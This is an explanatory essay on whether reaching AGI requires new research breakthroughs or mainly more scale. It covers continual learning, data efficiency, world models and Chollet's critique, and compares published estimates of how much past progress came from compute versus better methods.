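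The items on his list make his position less clear. He suggested that a model should use its input more efficiently by storing only what is important, as the brain does. That sounds like a targeted change to one part of the system. Continual learning looks more demanding. According to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), he told a summit in New Delhi in February that developers release models "kind of frozen". He also told Kantrowitz that nobody has solved the problem yet. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games from scratch by playing against itself, but Hassabis does not know whether such methods will work outside games.

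Comparing a future change with the Transformer doesn't settle whether it would be incremental or a breakthrough. Branwen thought the Transformer mainly made training cheaper, and someone who agrees could call another change of the same size incremental. Hassabis, whose colleagues at Google invented the Transformer, counts it as a breakthrough. The two could agree on what research is still missing and disagree only on what to call it.

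His estimate also depends on an unusually high bar for AGI. He told Kantrowitz that it must have all human cognitive abilities, including those Einstein used to develop general relativity and Picasso used to create a new kind of art, as well as physical skills. Kantrowitz objected that many would call such a system superintelligent. Hassabis replied that individual people have done these things, so a human brain is capable of them. A system that only had to do most office work might need fewer breakthroughs than he estimates, or none.

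Hassabis knows a great deal about unpublished research, but he gave no estimate of how much compute it would take to get continual learning or long-term planning from scale alone. His doubts about scaling therefore rest on expert judgment rather than measurement. He also has some stake in whether AGI needs new ideas. He told Kantrowitz that Google's many skilled researchers let it pursue scaling and new ideas together. Those researchers are worth more to Google if AGI does need new ideas.

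In September 2026, a month after moving from chief executive to chairman, Hassabis helped launch the DeepMind Institute, a group within the company that studies how society should prepare for AGI. According to *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind*, he and his fellow directors, Legg and James Manyika, wrote that AI still lacks the consistency and creativity of full AGI but that they expect these gaps to close soon. In January, Hassabis had told Kantrowitz that current systems were nowhere near the creativity he had in mind.

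## The case that a breakthrough is needed

Others who expect a breakthrough name much the same gaps as Hassabis. They say current systems do not learn after release, need far too much data, lack a working model of the physical world, and struggle with problems unlike those they trained on. They have mostly argued that scale alone won't close these gaps, but to refute the weak hypothesis they would have to show that scale combined with small changes won't close them.

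### Learning after release

A person who starts a new job usually improves for months, while a language model's weights stay fixed until its developer trains it again. The model can use whatever is in its input, but only until the conversation ends. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

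Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence (SSI), considers learning on the job part of the goal. In an interview that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said that a human is not an AGI in the usual sense, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He imagines building something like a brilliant 15-year-old who could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. By that standard, a model that can't learn after release falls short no matter how much it already knows.

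Continuing to train the model on new data as it arrives, the obvious remedy, can damage the skills it already has, because a network stores all its skills in the same parameters. Each training step reduces only the error on the current batch, and nothing in the step protects skills that the batch doesn't use. This does little harm during pretraining, because the batches mix many subjects and later ones repair the damage. When a developer trains a finished model on one new subject, the damage builds up. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s.

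Scale may not reduce forgetting. *CLaaS* (2026), a paper on learning from use, cites a finding by Yun Luo and colleagues that forgetting gets worse as language models grow. If this held at the largest sizes, it would be a clear example of a bottleneck that scale doesn't remove. But Luo and colleagues studied models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones also performed better at the start, so their performance had further to fall.

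O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured forgetting with invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They taught a model with 4 billion parameters twenty such facts, one after another, and then asked about the first nineteen. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when trained on two fixed statements of each fact, and 46% when trained on 24 varied examples of each, including rewordings, questions and consequences.

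How well the model remembered an early fact depended on how the researchers taught the later ones, and hardly at all on how they had taught the early fact itself. Even when the model failed every question about a fact taught by repetition, it still gave the original statement a higher probability than before training, typically keeping about 69% of the increase in log probability. Later training seems to have cut off access to these facts more than it erased them.

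Better training text alone raised the score from 1% to 46%, as the weak hypothesis would predict. But 46% is a poor score for nineteen simple facts, and a job involves thousands of facts. Another easy remedy, making each update overlap less with the earlier ones, only raised the score on harder questions from 44% to 47%.

Researchers have proposed many other remedies. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites methods such as replaying old material during new training and steering updates away from directions that matter for old skills. Three more approaches have attracted attention since 2025.

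Test-time training lets a model take a few training steps on the material it is given before it answers. In 2025 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues reported that this raised accuracy on a set of difficult reasoning tasks to 57.8%, from 50.5% when the same examples were only put in the prompt. But their method resets the model for each task, so the model doesn't accumulate what it learns.

Memory layers give a network a large table of entries, and each token uses only a few of them. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues updated only the entries that the model used much more for a new fact than for ordinary text. Teaching a model new facts this way lowered its score on general questions by 11%, compared with 89% for updating all the parameters and 71% for LoRA, which trains only a small add-on.

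Behrouz and colleagues base nested learning on the observation that a Transformer's parts update at two extreme speeds. Attention responds to every new token, while the layers that hold long-term knowledge never change after training. Their architecture, Hope, fills the gap with blocks that each update at a different interval. Fast blocks learn new material quickly but soon lose it, while slow blocks change little and keep it longer, so the network can partly recover what a fast block has lost. Another component learns how to modify itself.

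The researchers tested Hope on tasks in which new categories keep arriving and the model must still recognize the old ones. Hope was more accurate than the other continual-learning methods, and than a model with the examples in its prompt, on three datasets of user requests, banking questions and encyclopedia entries. These tasks are smaller and more clearly defined than a job, and good results on them are weak evidence of how the design would behave in a much larger model.

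Models may not need to change their parameters. Amodei hopes that a long input combined with broad training will be enough, and a model can also write notes to read in later sessions. O'Neill and colleagues provide some support for this. When they put the relevant fact in the prompt, the original model answered 91% of questions correctly, although the grading was more lenient than it was for the 46% result.

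Patel guesses that a new employee at SSI becomes productive within six months. Someone who reads and hears 30,000 words every working day would take in about 4 million words in that time, or 5 to 6 million tokens. A model can already take in about a million tokens. A somewhat longer input, or notes that keep only what matters, could cover the text of half a year's work. Notes are less promising for skills that people can't put into words. For example, a radiologist couldn't write down everything she has learned from years of looking at X-rays.

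Companies also have a practical reason to sell frozen models. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), the main drawback of updating a released model is that it loses its certification, because the test reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of parameters. Developers might keep their products frozen even if they had solved forgetting, so frozen products are weak evidence that forgetting remains unsolved.

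### Learning from less data

A person who reads and hears 30,000 words a day, a generous estimate, takes in about 220 million words by the age of 20. Chinchilla was trained on very roughly a trillion words, over 4,000 times as many, and developers have trained newer models on more.

The Chinchilla law gives a rough estimate of how a model would perform if it were trained on only as much language as a person encounters. For a model of Chinchilla's size trained on 220 million words, or about 310 million tokens, the data term rises from 0.16 to about 1.7 and the predicted loss from 1.94 to about 3.5. At that loss, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among more than thirty equally likely tokens, instead of seven. The exact loss is unreliable because 310 million tokens is far outside the range of the runs used to fit the formula, but nobody would expect such a model to hold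 a conversation.

Sutskever told Patel that the most fundamental problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He meant that they are harder to teach as well as that they need more data. A researcher can teach a student by showing her code and explaining how he thinks, but to teach a model, developers have to build practice tasks with rewards. He also described a programming model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

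Sutskever compared such models to a student who practices for 10,000 hours to win programming contests and memorizes every technique. Most people would expect a better career for another student who practices for 100 hours and also does well. He also suspects that developers choose practice tasks that resemble the public tests, perhaps without meaning to, which would make models do better on the tests than in everyday work.

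Amodei replies that evolution has already done much of the training for people. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which our ancestors depended on for hundreds of millions of years. He thinks it is a poor explanation for mathematics and programming, which are far too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. People still learn these quickly, so he concludes that they have a better way of learning. His argument is good against the idea that people are born with specialized knowledge of each subject, but weaker against the idea that evolution shaped general abilities that people also use in mathematics, such as keeping track of objects or following an argument.

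Supporters of the strong hypothesis reply that more scale might close the gap, since *Scaling* reports that larger models need fewer examples to learn a new task. In the Chinchilla law, a larger model can't make up for missing text, but Hoffmann and colleagues assumed this when they chose the formula, so the law can't settle the question.

If people do have a better learning method, it could still be a modest change to the current one. Sutskever said that he has ideas about it but that circumstances prevent him from discussing them. He did discuss value functions, which estimate during a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that she has made a mistake, while a model without a value function may have to finish a long task before it gets any feedback. Sutskever expects value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but he said that developers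 could do the same things without them, only more slowly. Value functions would therefore save compute, which fits the weak hypothesis. He also raised the possibility that human neurons do more computing than people think, in which case scale would explain part of the difference between how people and models learn.

Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and he thinks research now matters most again. He pointed out that researchers developed the Transformer on at most 64 graphics processors of 2017, so important ideas don't need the largest computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. That is a bold claim, since GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-3 after a smaller increase, though better methods contributed too. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep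 improving models but that "something important" would still be missing.

His company, SSI, has a stake in this view because it had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest competitors, and so needs ideas to matter more than budget.

### World models and learning from experience

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, explains the data gap differently. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes per second, as LeCun has estimated in lectures, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train the largest language models. By this estimate, children would learn from plenty of data, but of a different kind. Sutskever doubts this explanation. He remembers that at five he could recognize cars well enough for driving, although children that age are mostly at home and see little variety.

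LeCun also thinks that predicting one token after another is a poor way to reason. If each token has a small chance e of taking the answer irreversibly off course, independently of the others, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1% of the time. The weak point is the assumption that errors are irreversible, because a model that notices a mistake can go back and correct it, and developers now train models to do so. Sutskever's story about the two bugs shows that such corrections can fail, but it doesn't support a formula that makes every long answer almost certain to be wrong.

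LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a list of numbers that describes a piece of input. During training, one network turns the visible part of a video into embeddings, and a slowly changing copy of that network does the same for the hidden part. A predictor uses the visible part's embeddings to predict those of the hidden part, and training reduces the distance between the predicted embeddings and the ones the copy produced.

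The system doesn't predict the picture itself, so it can ignore unpredictable details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. It could also make its predictions perfect but useless by giving every input the same embedding, which the slow copy helps to prevent. In the hierarchical version, H-JEPA, lower levels predict the next moments in detail and higher levels predict further ahead in outline. To plan, the system predicts the results of different actions and chooses the actions whose results are closest to its goal.

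In 2025 LeCun and colleagues at Meta published V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could control robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, moving objects to match a picture of the desired result. That is very little robot data for such a skill, although the tasks were simple. LeCun's approach also relies on scale, given the million hours of video. V-JEPA 2 is evidence that predicting embeddings works for robots, but it does not show that a language model trained on images and video as well as text would fail at the same tasks.

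A report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) contains a stronger version of the argument. Its chapter on embodied AI says that an agent cannot learn how to act by reading text or watching video, because it has to try things and see what happens. V-JEPA 2 learned mostly from watching video and needed only a little data on action, so the requirement may be easy to meet in practice. But the chapter also says that an agent can learn about causes without a body.

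Rich Sutton agrees that agents should learn by acting, but he thinks it matters less that an agent has a body than that it learns from the consequences of its actions. Pretraining does not correct a model when its advice turns out badly. His Alberta Plan therefore describes an agent with no separate training phase. At every step, the agent observes its surroundings, receives a reward, and updates its behavior, its value function and its model of the world.

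In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver used DeepMind's AlphaProof as an example. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. But AlphaProof also started from a pretrained language model, so it is a better example of adding experience to existing methods than of replacing them. The same is true of the reinforcement learning that AI companies now use. It lets models learn from consequences only until release, whereas Sutton wants an agent that never stops learning.

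Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2024) showed that current methods aren't suited to this. They used standard methods to train a network on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about what a far simpler network achieves. This problem is separate from forgetting, because the network was getting worse at learning anything new. The researchers largely solved it by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values.

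### Recombination and new solutions

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, objects to how language models use what they have learned. *Scaling* explains his argument that a model builds up a store of templates during training, then retrieves and combines them for each prompt. A simple template is the shift in the model's embeddings that turns "king" into "queen" and also "man" into "woman", and large models hold millions of far more complex ones. Chollet contrasts retrieving and combining templates with synthesis, working out a new solution from first principles.

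One of Chollet's examples is the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a key of 3, "cat" becomes "fdw". Chollet said in 2024 that models could manage keys of 3 or 5 but failed with 13, because they had memorized particular solutions instead of learning the rule. His choice of 13 is puzzling, because it is the most common key on the internet, and Thomas McCoy and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 did better with 13 than with 2. Their result still supports his general point, because a model that understood the rule would do equally well with any key. When McCoy and colleagues tested the reasoning model o1 in 2024, it did much better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks, but it still did best when the right answer was a likely piece of text.

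The other example is the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. A model that has learned "A is B" often can't name A when asked about B. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. Training on "A is B" makes the model more likely to produce B after A, but not A after B. This is mainly a failure of recall, rather than of causal reasoning as *Scaling* presents it, because models can reverse a fact if it is in the prompt. Olga Golovneva and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on text in both directions reduces the problem. The reversal curse is therefore a poor argument for a breakthrough, since a targeted change to training reduces it.

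Both examples come from older models, and they don't show that recombination has an upper limit. Every computer program is a combination of a few basic instructions, so a system that only recombines could in principle produce any program. The difficulty is finding the right combination for an unfamiliar problem without an impossibly long search. *Scaling* takes a similar view and suggests the real issue may be efficiency, because synthesis might reach the same abilities with far less compute and data. If so, Chollet has identified a bottleneck, but it is still unclear whether removing it requires a fundamentally new idea.

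### What surveys of researchers show

The AAAI report also included a survey of 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported that 76% considered "scaling up current AI approaches" unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

People often cite this figure as a judgment on language models. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, for example, described the question as being about scaling up large language models. The wording covers all current approaches, which makes the skepticism broader, but respondents had to decide what counted as current. The study ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, just as reasoning models were appearing. Respondents could also choose which topics to answer questions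 on. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI, so the 76% may refer to far fewer than 475 people.

Even taken at face value, the result doesn't favor the breakthrough view over the weak hypothesis, because supporters of both would answer "unlikely". IBM's *Beyond big models* quotes Francesca Rossi, who led the panel, as recommending "integrating different approaches, not just making models bigger", which also fits both views. One of the questions on reasoning comes closer to separating them. Of those who answered these questions, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, meaning they use explicit rules and logic. This would be a large change to today's models, though symbolic techniques are decades old and already in use. The AAAI panel listed as an open question whether human-level reasoning needs breakthroughs beyond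 both language models and symbolic methods.

In 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was too quick to conclude that AGI would need "a real paradigm shift" if scaling failed in any one of three ways: there might be too little data, there might be too little compute, or some important tasks might not improve with scale. A shortage of data or compute could also lead developers to use what they have more efficiently.

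Marcus's example of a task where scale did not help was a test of implied meaning by Laura Ruis and colleagues. If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the answer is "I wore gloves", the model has to understand that this means no. Size made little difference for most models, and the best scored 80.6%. Marcus thought this might spell "game over for scaling". The best results came from models with extra training to follow instructions. In a later version of the study, GPT-4 did about as well as the average person when the researchers asked it to reason step by step.

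## How much of past progress came from scale

GPT-4 was trained with far more compute than the models in the original test of implied meaning, but OpenAI had also improved its training methods, and the researchers had changed the prompt. Its higher score therefore doesn't show how much scale contributed. The same problem applies to the whole history of language models, because developers improved their methods as they increased compute.

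### What "main driver" can mean

The weak hypothesis calls scale the main driver of progress, which could be a claim about shares, about dependence or about returns.

One claim about past progress is that scale accounts for a larger share of the measured improvement than better methods do. The AI Safety Atlas, for example, attributes 65% of the improvement to scale and 35% to better methods.

Some people argue that better methods would have failed, or never appeared, without growing scale. A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that researchers would have missed most of their algorithmic discoveries if computing had stayed at the same price, because they find good methods by trial and error and could not have afforded the trials. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post by a co-author of two of the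 estimates below, adds that training on human feedback would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. The benefit of more compute also depends on methods, since a developer limited to LSTMs would get much less out of today's computers. If progress needs both, removing either would stop it, which a percentage split between them cannot show.

The share of past progress that came from scale doesn't settle whether a developer's next dollar would buy more progress if spent on compute than on research or data. A method that halves the compute needed for a training run saves $500,000 on a $1 million run and $50 million on a $100 million run, so a company gains more from better methods as it spends more on compute. A company that owes most of its past progress to scale could therefore still make more progress by hiring researchers than by buying more compute.

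Researchers have mostly tried to measure shares.

### The estimate behind 65% and 35%

The textbook's split comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gathered results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and had enough information to use about 231 of them. Most results came from some 200 papers, but the researchers tested 25 models themselves. They measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or from Penn Treebank, an older standard collection.

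Ho and colleagues started from the Chinchilla law and assumed that better methods make every parameter and every token count for more as the years pass:

L = A/(N·e^(aT))^α + B/(D·e^(bT))^β

where

- T is the number of years since a reference date;
- a is the yearly rate at which better methods make parameters more effective;
- b is the same rate for training tokens.

If b is 0.69, for example, a billion tokens lower the loss as much as two billion did a year earlier. Since compute is about 6ND, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 0.69/(a + b) years. The main fits leave out the floor E because the data were not enough to estimate it reliably.

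Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each one predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 6.1 months, and the median across versions was 7.5. They summarize this as about 8 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. At 8 months, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. At 2 months the factor would be 64, and at 22 months only 1.5. The first version of the paper gave a much narrower interval, from 5 to 14 months.

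Ho and colleagues' halving time implies that better methods from 2014 to 2023 were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Actual training compute grew by a factor of about a million according to the paper's text, or 17 million according to its chart. Because these factors multiply, Ho and colleagues compare their logarithms, which add. A factor of 17 million is 7.2 orders of magnitude and a factor of 22,000 is 4.3, so scale's share of the total is 7.2/11.5, or about 62%. Using a factor of a million for compute growth instead gives 58%.

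The paper puts the share of scale at "slightly under two-thirds", and Epoch AI's summary puts the contribution of algorithms at roughly half that of compute. The textbook's 65% is therefore a fair reading, though slightly high. It is a share of the growth in effective compute, not of the growth in what models can do. It also depends heavily on the use of a logarithmic scale, since comparing 17 million with 22,000 directly would give scale 99.9% of the credit.

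Ho and colleagues also divided the credit using Shapley values, a technique from game theory. It switches each factor from its value in an old model to its value in a new one, in every possible order, and averages how much each switch lowers the predicted error. Between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, more parameters and data accounted for about 76% of the predicted improvement, and better use of data for about 24%. Between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-2, the split was 95% to 5%. The formula estimates the gain from better methods only from the time elapsed, so it could attribute little to them over the single year between those two models. Across all the comparisons, the researchers put scale's share at 60 to 95%, and the textbook's figure is near the bottom of that range.

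The split of credit between scale and better methods also depends on the performance target researchers choose. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains this problem using an earlier study of image recognition, which found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. Scale gets most of the credit if the target is easy enough that the old methods would have reached it with a little more compute, but better methods get nearly all of it if the target is so hard that the old methods might have needed an enormous amount.

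Ho and colleagues obtained the 22,000-fold saving by extending a yearly rate over nine years. Nobody has directly observed it, and their data showed no saving as large as 10,000-fold. They could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text, and they left out post-training. They estimated that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 9.6, which is 23% of the total gain when measured in orders of magnitude. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gain in its own experiments to the Transformer, at 2023 compute levels.

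### Laboratories with better methods

The economics of AI companies may also distort the estimate. Ho and colleagues assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods in a given year, which is clearly untrue. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) explains how this assumption could bias the estimate.

If one company has better methods than its rivals and also trains on more data, its models will have a lower loss for both reasons. The formula attributes the whole improvement to data, so the estimate of algorithmic progress comes out too low. If the company instead saves money by using less data because its methods already give it the best model, more data will seem less useful than it is, and the estimate will come out too high. Whitfill considers both patterns plausible.

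He tested the size of the effect with a simulation that used the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper and set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. When he gave laboratories with better methods somewhat more data (a correlation of 0.5), the standard method gave an estimate of 16.5%. When he gave them somewhat less (a correlation of −0.5), it gave 93%. He warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, because they depend on how much he let laboratories differ.

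Whitfill also made a rough guess at the actual error. In experiments that keep the methods fixed, the exponent for data is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. They divided by this exponent to get the rate of progress, so an exponent that is too small makes progress look too fast, here by a factor of about nine. With the correction, a halving time of 8 months would become 6 years. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, better methods would have saved a factor of about 3 between 2014 and 2023 instead of 22,000, and scale's share would rise to about 94%.

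The correction is probably too large. The experimental exponent comes from a formula with a floor, which Ho and colleagues left out. Without a floor, a curve needs a small exponent to flatten as the real one does. Kaplan and colleagues also left the floor out and found exponents below 0.1. However, Ho and colleagues report that adding a floor made little difference to their halving time. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and says the two studies could differ for many other reasons. But his general objection stands, and the co-author who wrote the newsletter post for Epoch AI accepts that it is potentially devastating. Whitfill proposes experiments in which researchers assign the methods and the compute themselves.

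### Later estimates

Newer estimates are mostly higher, partly because researchers have changed what they measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used test scores instead of loss. It assigned a capability number to each of 179 models and a difficulty number to each of 38 benchmarks, choosing the numbers that best explained 1,324 scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. This common scale allowed comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

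They then assumed that capability equals k·ln(F) + b, where F is training compute, k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in a family share a recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

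This figure depends heavily on k, which the researchers estimated from twelve models. The less compute adds to capability, the more of the improvement better methods must explain. The factor is about 4 with k from the Llama 2 family and about 20 with k from Llama 3.1. Including statistical error, the range is 1 to 50. The central estimate was 9 when the researchers followed the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

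Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and that better methods alone would have raised it by about 0.3 units. This is slightly more than half of the improvement, which challenges the claim that scale contributed more than methods. But their range for methods is 0.1 to 0.5 units, or roughly a fifth to nine-tenths of the improvement, so scale could still have contributed most.

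*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate, but it measures something different from the others, namely how quickly developers can reproduce a capability with less compute once somebody has achieved it. The analysis, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, tracks the smallest amount of training compute that had been enough to reach each of about a dozen scores on a combined benchmark. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold.

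The results for different scores ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. In the comments on the full post, a reader argued that the method was unreliable and that a few inefficient models, such as xAI's Grok 3, explained the high average. When the author removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama model, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The reader withdrew the point about those models but still objected to the wide spread. Later models may also do better because developers tune them to the tests or spend more compute on each answer. The author's overall guess for the next year was a factor of 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

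Matching existing capabilities is easier than reaching new ones, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one. Even a rapid fall in the cost of old capabilities is therefore weak evidence about what produced the new ones.

In a 2025 essay, Amodei, who runs training projects, uses "compute multiplier" to mean much the same thing as a compute-equivalent gain, but he measures it in money, so a multiplier of 2 halves the cost of a given result. He says every leading company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes finds ones of about 2, and occasionally finds one of about 10. He guesses that together they amount to a multiplier of about 4 a year, up from 1.68 in a 2020 estimate by his team.

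The table compares the estimates. The last column shows the share of progress that came from scale, measured logarithmically, if training compute grows fourfold a year, the rate Epoch AI has estimated.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Scale's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss after pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8× (1.5–64×) | 57% |
| The same, with the ninefold correction by Whitfill | Loss after pretraining | 1.1× | 92% |
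| Amodei | Experience at leading companies | 4× | 50% |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmark scores of the best models | 6× (1–50×) | 44% |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training, including post-training | 10× (2–50×) | 38% |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 16–60× | Not comparable |

Scale contributed more to past progress than better methods only if those methods cut the compute needed for the same performance by less than a factor of 4 a year. Published estimates of this rate are too uncertain to show which contributed more, but they make it unlikely that either contributed almost nothing, unless Whitfill's correction is entirely right.

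### What counts as algorithmic progress

The estimates also combine very different kinds of improvement. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) sorts these improvements into five categories. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, says he has never trained a language model and asks readers to treat his numbers as guesses.

- Changes to the learning algorithm itself, such as the architecture. Apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he thinks these have made training less than 10 times as efficient since 2018. He credits mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a network's parameters for each token, with a factor of 2 or 3.
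- Changes that make long inputs practical. Byrnes thinks these are important but doesn't know how to put a number on them.
- Adjustments to particular hardware and training setups. These might give a factor of 20 over a careless first version, but they have a ceiling, because a chip cannot do useful work more than 100% of the time.
- Better data, including text from paid experts, text that other models have generated, and better filtering.
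- Changes that give models new uses or abilities instead of saving compute, such as training on human feedback, handling images and using tools.

Most people take "algorithmic progress" to mean improvements in the learning algorithm, and Byrnes's factor of 10 for those amounts to only about 30% a year. His estimate is uncertain, since he first guessed a factor of 3 to 5 and raised it after readers objected, but even 30% a year is far below the rates in the table. He thinks much of the 8-month halving time comes from older inventions that save more compute as models grow.

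Byrnes also finds Amodei's estimate hard to believe. A factor of 4 a year comes to about 16,000 over seven years. Even if progress was slower at first, he thinks Amodei must mean a total of at least 3,000, and he suspects double counting. Suppose a company's chips do useful work 60% of the time. It buys twice as many chips, but they spend longer waiting for one another, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company now has twice as much useful compute, but if it counts both a doubling from the chips and a factor of 1.5 from the engineers' work, it appears to have gained a factor of 3.

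This explanation is plausible, but Byrnes has no access to Anthropic's records and can't show that Amodei counted this way. Amodei does say that multipliers include better ways of running a model on its hardware. He may also be counting better data, and a company with proprietary data could have gained more from it than outsiders realize.

Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small model by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy reports that it matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might come from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning algorithms (5), adjustments to the hardware (2.5) and better data (8). GPT-2 trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas Karpathy used a carefully filtered collection of educational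 pages.

Byrnes chose most of these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. The total is more informative. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is about 100-fold, or slightly less than a factor of 2 a year, whereas a halving time of 8 months would imply about 1,400-fold. The comparison is imperfect because Ho and colleagues measured loss rather than test scores, but it suggests a slower rate for models as small as GPT-2.

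Similar estimates can also mislead, because they may measure different things. Byrnes points out that three well-known figures look alike: the 8-month halving time, Amodei's factor of 4, and the factor of about 3 in *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). But the last figure measures the falling price of running models, which Byrnes attributes mainly to small models that learned from larger ones.

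If better data contributed as much as Byrnes thinks, dividing progress between scale and algorithms leaves out a major factor. The newsletter post for Epoch AI also attributes much of the progress to better data and notes that a single data supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. Improving data is different from adding more tokens or changing the architecture. A supporter of the weak hypothesis could call it a targeted change to training, while a supporter of the strong one could call it another input that money can buy.

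### Small models that beat larger ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker goes further than these estimates and argues that scale is ceasing to be the main driver of progress. She asked whether bigger is always better in a 2024 essay on regulation, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, and developed her answer in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. In her view, the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and small models now routinely beat much larger ones.

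Two of Hooker's examples are Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. The number before each "B" is the parameter count in billions. Dubach (2026) explains in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker also found a systematic trend of smaller models outperforming larger ones in two years of entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download.

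Fewer parameters don't necessarily mean less compute. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology observed that developers have made models smaller but trained them for longer. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, using roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP, while Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Hooker's example still holds, since the smaller model used about a fifth of the compute. Both versions of the Chinchilla constants also predict a lower loss for Falcon, so better methods or better data must have made up the difference. BLOOM is a weaker example because it had only about two training tokens per parameter, the same imbalance that held back Gopher.

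A small model's abilities may also come from a larger model. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger model's output. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. But developers had to train BERT first, so the two models together took 103% of BERT's compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, which makes the saving look like pure algorithmic progress. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but developers need another method to build a model more capable than any teacher.

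Distillation probably doesn't explain every case. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their data and still found a factor of about 6 a year. They also did not know of any distillation in the small Llama 3.1 models.

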